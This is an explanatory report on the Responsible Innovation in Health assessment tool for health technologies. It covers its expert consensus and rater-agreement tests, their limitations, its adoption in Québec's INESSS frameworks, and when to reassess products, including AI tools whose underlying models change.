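| Item | Rated 4 or 5 | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the premise that digital technologies affect the determinants of health | 70% | 1.8 |
| Applicability of the criterion on disclosing key risks | 71% | 1.8 |
| Clarity of care-centric interoperability | 75% | 1.3 |
| Suitability of the scale for programming and software eco-responsibility | 75% | 1.3 |

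Using a threshold of 51%, rather than the 70% used in the 2024 HTA study, made no difference to the results, because every item that passed had the support of at least 80% of those who rated it. The four items that failed also had clear majorities, and failed only because opinions were too spread out. The small number of raters is more of a concern. Only nine or ten experts rated some of the premises in the second round, so one person could move the result by ten percentage points or more.

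The failure of the disclosure criterion matters most, because a product that doesn't meet it is excluded before anyone grades its attributes. The team says it revised the tool to address all the criticisms from the second round, but it did not hold a third, so the experts never voted on the final wording.

### The digital rater test

Rocha de Oliveira and teammate Lysanne Rivard then graded 25 digital technologies. The team chose these from a list of 45 to get a mix of purposes, care settings and types of developer. According to Obvia's project description, the test was meant to cover 25 AI applications, but the final sample had 13 technologies with AI and 12 without.

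| New component | Percent agreement | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency, after revision | 99% | 0.964 |
| Care-centric interoperability | 96% | 0.865 |
| Software frugality | 94% | 0.837 |
| Data governance | 95% | 0.881 |
| Programming and software eco-responsibility | 100% | 0.994 |
| Disclosure of how developers reduced bias (AI only) | 85% | 0.792 |

The raters agreed completely on the other screening items that the team tested. Agreement was weakest on the AI-only disclosure item, with a confidence interval of 0.443 to 1. The raters agreed on 85% of the 13 AI products and disagreed about two, and in real use each disagreement would decide whether the assessment went ahead. The experts had also failed to agree on the disclosure criterion, so this is the part of the digital version that most needs more testing.

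The raters agreed almost perfectly on the grades for software eco-responsibility, although the experts had not reached consensus on whether the scale was suitable. The raters' agreement supports the scale's reliability but does not establish its validity.

Human agency reached only moderate agreement at first. After the team revised the definition and repeated the test, the coefficient rose to 0.964. Finding and fixing such problems was one of the study's aims, according to the team, and the clearer definition may well explain much of the improvement. But the study had only two raters, who already knew the attribute and its earlier problems when they repeated the test, so new raters would have been a better check.

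The published coefficients cover only the new components, not the digital version's overall score, the two hardware attributes or the seven attributes kept from the original. Those seven include health inequalities and inclusiveness, which had the weakest agreement in 2019. The team regards its earlier work on the original tool as a strength of the study, but that work did not show how reliably raters can judge, for example, the effect of a diagnostic algorithm on health inequalities.

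### Raters from inside the team

All the published agreement figures come from three raters, each a co-author of the paper that reports their ratings. Rocha de Oliveira took part in both tests. He and Rivard had also helped to revise the digital version after the expert survey, so they were applying scales they had helped to write. They would know the intended meaning of an ambiguous phrase, which a hospital manager or an outside researcher might misread.

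The team did not choose the raters or the technologies at random, and both papers acknowledge that this limits what anyone can infer from the results. Silva and colleagues say they wanted to see whether the tool gives consistent results "under the right conditions", and they call for tests with less experienced raters. The 2023 paper says that reliability depends on raters who know the tool well. Testing under favourable conditions is a reasonable first step, but the coefficients are probably closer to the best users can expect than to what they will typically get.

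The raters also worked from evidence that the team had already compiled. Silva and colleagues worried that each rater in the 2019 test knew more about the innovations they had researched themselves, which may have affected the grades. Any resulting loss of agreement was probably smaller than the gain from the shared spreadsheet of excerpts, which removed a major source of disagreement. Two teams that gather their own evidence may find different documents, and one may leave an attribute blank where the other gives it a C. Neither study tested agreement between teams that gathered evidence separately.

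In the digital test, start-ups tended to publish less than large firms, so Lehoux filled gaps in the profiles with material adapted from other developers' websites until the raters had enough information to grade every item for all 25 technologies. This is acceptable for testing whether two people read a scale in the same way, but it means that some profiles did not fully describe a real product and that the test could not show how often missing information would prevent an assessment. The 2023 paper does warn that independent studies are likely to be scarce for new digital products, and advises raters to remain critical of what developers say about themselves.

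### Whether scores predict outcomes

Researchers could test whether the tool's scores predict outcomes only by scoring a group of technologies early and comparing the scores with costs, access and health several years later. As of December 2026, there appears to be no such study, and no reliability test by people outside the team that developed the tool.

Related research has addressed other questions. *Responsible innovation assessment tools* (Guimarães, Amorim and Almeida, 2022) reviewed 119 publications and identified 16 dimensions and 60 sub-dimensions for measuring responsible innovation. *To What Extent Can Digital Health Technologies Comply With the Principles of Responsible Innovation?* (2024) used the RIH framework to explore how people in a health organisation viewed its principles, and noted that there was little empirical evidence on putting such principles into practice.

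The lack of a predictive study matters because Silva and colleagues predict that innovations with key responsibility features are "by design more likely to generate greater social, economic and environmental value". Stahl gave a reason for doubt in *Who is Responsible for Responsible Innovation?*, a comment on the team's earlier work, arguing that whether a new information technology saves money and widens access depends on the environment in which people use it, not on the technology itself. The tool partly accounts for this because raters grade a technology for a particular region. But they can't know how well a hospital there will introduce it, or whether the health system will pay for it.

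The grades for business model and inclusiveness describe how an organisation behaves, so they are not forecasts. If a company charges poorer buyers less, for example, the framework counts that as responsible whatever happens later. The grade for health inequalities does involve a forecast, because an A means that the technology reduces those inequalities. The two raters in 2019 agreed least on this grade.

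## Use by innovators, funders and policymakers

Trained raters can use the RIH tool to formally assess and score an available product. Developers, funders and purchasers can also use its nine attributes as guidance when they design a device, write a funding call or choose a supplier. Using the attributes this way doesn't require raters or a consensus meeting, but it doesn't produce a valid score.

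Some researchers and public bodies draw on the RIH framework without using the tool. Most of the documented activity in Québec since 2024 has been of this kind.

### Who scores and who uses the results

Silva and colleagues hope to reach a wide audience, including policymakers, investors, foundations, incubators and the university offices that commercialise research. Most of these users would need researchers to do the scoring.

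Hiring two qualified raters is a burden for a small firm, and it might not be enough. A start-up that nobody outside the company has studied can't reach the evidence threshold for a meaningful score, however responsible its product is. It can still read the scales to see what an A would require.

Funders would find it difficult to score every application with the tool. An agency with 40 applications would need 80 independent sets of grades and 40 consensus meetings, and many of the proposed products would fail screening because they don't exist yet. Silva and colleagues suggest that policymakers instead use the definitions of the attributes in calls for research proposals. For example, an agency could require applicants to explain how they will use patients' input in the design, which is part of the requirement for an A in inclusiveness. The agency would then be judging a plan, so it could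 not describe the winning project as having a high RIH score.

Formal scoring suits purchasing better, because hospitals buy existing products, which researchers may have studied. Silva and colleagues think the tool could support purchasing decisions that consider environmental effects and suppliers' business practices as well as price. They want it to complement cost-effectiveness analysis, which a hospital would still need to compare a new device with its current one.

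According to Silva and colleagues, an earlier study by team members Rivard and Lehoux found that health innovators in Québec and Ontario supported several parts of the framework. The innovators also called for policies and regulations that would give them incentives to design and sell more responsible products.

### Combining assessment with design

In 2020, Lehoux, Silva, Rivard and Rocha de Oliveira published a study applying the tool to 16 innovations from Canada and Brazil, using public sources and interviews. Its title refers to "the need to reconcile formative and summative ends" in tools for business. A summative assessment judges a product as it stands, while a formative one helps people improve it as they work. Fondazione Bassetti describes the study as examining how the two complement each other.

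Each approach can reduce a weakness of the other. Outside raters have less reason than the developer to be generous, but they may arrive after the main decisions have been made. A developer who uses the attributes during design can still change the product, but may judge it too kindly. In its article for The Conversation, the team warns that a lack of clear criteria and methods can lead to "responsibility washing", whether or not a company intends it. A company that has worked through the attributes on its own can truthfully say that it considered them, but advertising a grade that no independent rater gave would be responsibility washing.

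The team's 2022 book for practitioners develops the formative side by turning the attributes into a design compass, which guides designers' choices, and a design brief, in which they set out what a product should achieve. The team presents this brief as separate from the assessment tool, and the book covers scoring in a separate chapter, after the one on design decisions.

The design chapter has three steps. Designers look for synergies between attributes, then for tensions, and then decide which trade-offs and compromises to accept. A hypothetical blood pressure monitor for home use shows how this could work:

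- **Synergy:** a replaceable battery makes the monitor cheaper to own and reduces waste, which helps both frugality and eco-responsibility.
- **Tension:** sending readings over the internet lets a nurse follow patients at home, but excludes patients who have no connection, so a gain in level of care may worsen health inequalities.
- **Compromise:** the monitor could also store readings for the patient to bring to a clinic. Those patients would lose the immediate follow-up but could still use the device.

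These choices are cheap while the monitor is a drawing. They also require designers to discuss conflicts that an overall score can hide.

The book also refers readers to practical aids from other organisations, including an ecodesign assessment from the Estonian Design Centre, the British government's data ethics framework, a Canadian government privacy guide for businesses and a Swedish agency's framework for identifying ethical issues. A small firm could use several of these without hiring a researcher.

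### What Québec's HTA institute has adopted

The clearest policy use of the RIH framework is at the Institut national d'excellence en santé et en services sociaux (INESSS), Québec's HTA institute. In July 2026, INESSS published a framework for all its scientific staff. Wagner, Oliver and Sénécal (2026) write in *Cadre d'appréciation de la valeur des interventions en santé* that it draws on the RIH framework and aims to support responsible innovation. They cite the 2018 paper that introduced RIH but not the 2020 paper on the tool.

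The INESSS framework has 17 criteria in five dimensions: population, clinical, organisational, economic and sociocultural. It shares topics with RIH, such as the burden of disease, frugality, user involvement and the developer's business model, but uses a different method, as the table shows.

| Topic | RIH tool | INESSS framework |
|---|---|---|
| Health need | Rank within the region's burden of disease | Severity or number of people affected, plus the extent of unmet need |
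| Safety and effectiveness | A yes-or-no screening criterion | Clinical criteria, with comparisons to existing options where relevant |
| Environment | One attribute | A consideration within all five dimensions |
| Conflicts between values | Visible in the grades, averaged in the score | Discussed in deliberation |
| Result | Nine grades and an overall score | Findings that inform recommendations |

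Wagner and colleagues expect that no intervention will create value on every criterion, and that some will reduce value on a few. Assessors weigh these conflicts with the common good in mind. They may use only the parts of the framework relevant to a decision, whereas RIH raters must document at least seven attributes to produce a meaningful score.

The INESSS framework also addresses the RIH tool's weakness on rare diseases. INESSS assessors can give weight to a condition because it is severe or because existing care leaves patients' serious needs unmet. Wagner and colleagues explicitly mention rare diseases.

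The INESSS publication closest to the tool itself is *L'appréciation de la valeur des technologies numériques en santé* (Mailhot and Plamondon, 2026), a guide to digital technologies for assessors, innovators and decision-makers. Mailhot and Plamondon adapted their definition of a digital technology from In Fieri, along with the rule that an environmental assessment should cover only the components a product needs to work and deliver its service. Like the digital version of the tool, the guide treats the environmental effects of hardware and software separately. An English edition, *Assessing the Value of Digital Technologies in Health and Social Services*, followed in June 2026.

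The guide includes a fictional example of an AI product that screens for a common chronic condition. The assessors note that it outperformed traditional tests under controlled conditions, but that nobody has shown how well it works in ordinary care. It produces many false positives. Its training data came from people with few other illnesses and no major disabilities, and the developer consulted few stakeholders. An RIH rater would use several of the same facts to assign grades, whereas Mailhot and Plamondon give no RIH score and leave the findings for decision-makers to weigh.

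*Lexique sur le thème de l'innovation* (Plamondon and Lehoux, 2024), an earlier INESSS document, defines common terms for people working on innovation in Québec's health system. The health ministry's innovation office commissioned it. It bases its definition of value on INESSS's five dimensions. It also distinguishes evaluations that are part of the innovation work from those that are independent of it, which is similar to the distinction between formative and summative assessment.

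INESSS's *Innovation reference documents* also lists a general guide to value assessment and a tool for prioritizing innovations. Together, the July framework, the digital guide and the lexicon are good evidence that INESSS has adopted ideas from RIH and some wording from In Fieri, but they are not evidence that it scores technologies with the RIH tool.

This is also not an independent endorsement. Two of the tool's creators work at INESSS, Lehoux as scientific vice-president and Silva as a health economist, and both contributed to the 2026 documents. They could argue for their ideas there, though they also had to persuade people outside the original team, since many other staff members took part.

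Researchers have also applied the framework to health technology assessment (HTA) more broadly. *HTA responsiveness to today's challenges to health systems* argues that HTA agencies should consider the direction of innovation as well as its speed. It names four challenges on which agencies could inform decision-makers: equitable access, the workforce, accountable trade-offs in policy, and environmental sustainability.

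The Montréal team did most of the published scoring. The team scored the 25 innovations in the 2019 reliability test, the 16 innovations from Canada and Brazil, and the 25 digital technologies. Hospitals and funders may be using either version of the tool internally without publishing the results.

### Obstacles inside a hospital

An organisation may agree with the framework but find it hard to act on. *To What Extent Can Digital Health Technologies Comply With the Principles* draws on interviews with 29 people involved in developing, buying or using digital technologies at a large Canadian academic health centre. The researchers used the RIH framework to analyse the interviews but did not score any products with the tool.

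They found that attention to responsible innovation depended mainly on five factors:

- an organisational culture that promotes it in everyday practices;
- money, equipment and expertise, including expertise in environmental sustainability;
- whether HTA looks beyond effectiveness, safety and cost;
- the scope of the laws and regulations on approving and using digital technologies;
- the influence of the market, including venture capital, on federal and provincial innovation policy.

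A hospital can work on its own culture and budget, but it has little control over the other three. For example, managers who want to buy the product with the best record on energy use need purchasing rules that let them do so and someone who can judge that record. An RIH scorecard would help them only if they had both.

The interviews came from one institution and recorded what people thought helped or hindered them. They can't show how much each factor matters, or whether the same five would come up in a small clinic. The third factor does fit INESSS's later work, as its 2026 framework extends HTA well beyond effectiveness, safety and cost.

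### The timing problem

The team's aim of influencing innovations early is hard to reconcile with the screening criteria. Silva and colleagues see "little point" in applying the tool before studies have shown that an innovation is safe and effective.

In the INESSS lexicon, Plamondon and Lehoux divide the life of an innovation into four phases. During development, people identify a need and build prototypes. During pre-deployment, they test the innovation in real care settings and seek any approvals it needs. During deployment, it spreads to everyone eligible. Optimisation covers later changes, including withdrawal. A ready-to-use product that its intended users can obtain is usually at or near deployment, so formal scoring misses most of the first two phases.

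Silva and colleagues consider an assessment early enough if it can still change the innovation. There is no single deadline, because services, devices and software take different amounts of time to develop.

This answer works well for attributes that are easy to change after launch. A company can introduce lower prices for poorer buyers or stop selling users' data years later, and software developers can rewrite much of a product. The answer is less convincing for an implant, where a new material may require new safety studies, or for a device that only specialists can operate. By the time raters can score such a product, its purpose and the level of care it needs are largely fixed.

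Developers who use the attributes as guidance can also prepare for later scoring. If they record how they consulted patients and collect data on materials and energy use, and independent researchers then study the product, raters will have better sources than promotional material.

### When to assess again

Silva and colleagues stress that a score describes an innovation at one point in time. The product, its development, the organisation behind it and the available evidence can all change. A new study might supply missing information about an attribute and change the score, even if the product stayed the same.

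The menstrual cup from the 2020 study shows why a change of owner matters. It scored 41 ÷ 9 = 4.6, with a B for its business model. Suppose a conventional company bought the enterprise and dropped its social mission, free distribution and any other feature that counted towards that grade. The business model would fall to a D and the score to 38 ÷ 9 = 4.2, still in the top band. The grades for frugality and health inequalities would probably fall too, because young women would have to pay for the same cup. If the new owner had a record of harmful conduct, the cup would fail screening and should have no score.

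Digital products change more often. Mailhot and Plamondon warn that a new version can differ so much from the original that assessors may treat it as a separate technology, and that the product on sale may not be the one researchers studied. They also list the possible sale of the company among the risks.

Generative AI makes this more pressing. If a supplier replaces the model behind a clinical chatbot, the accuracy of its answers, its energy use and its handling of patients' data may change even though the product keeps the same name. Mailhot and Plamondon tell assessors to look at how often an AI product gives false answers and whether its performance holds up after updates. The digital version of the RIH tool has no separate attribute for accuracy, so raters would have to consider false answers mainly when they screen for safety and effectiveness. They would need to repeat that screening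 for the new model before relying on any of the old grades.
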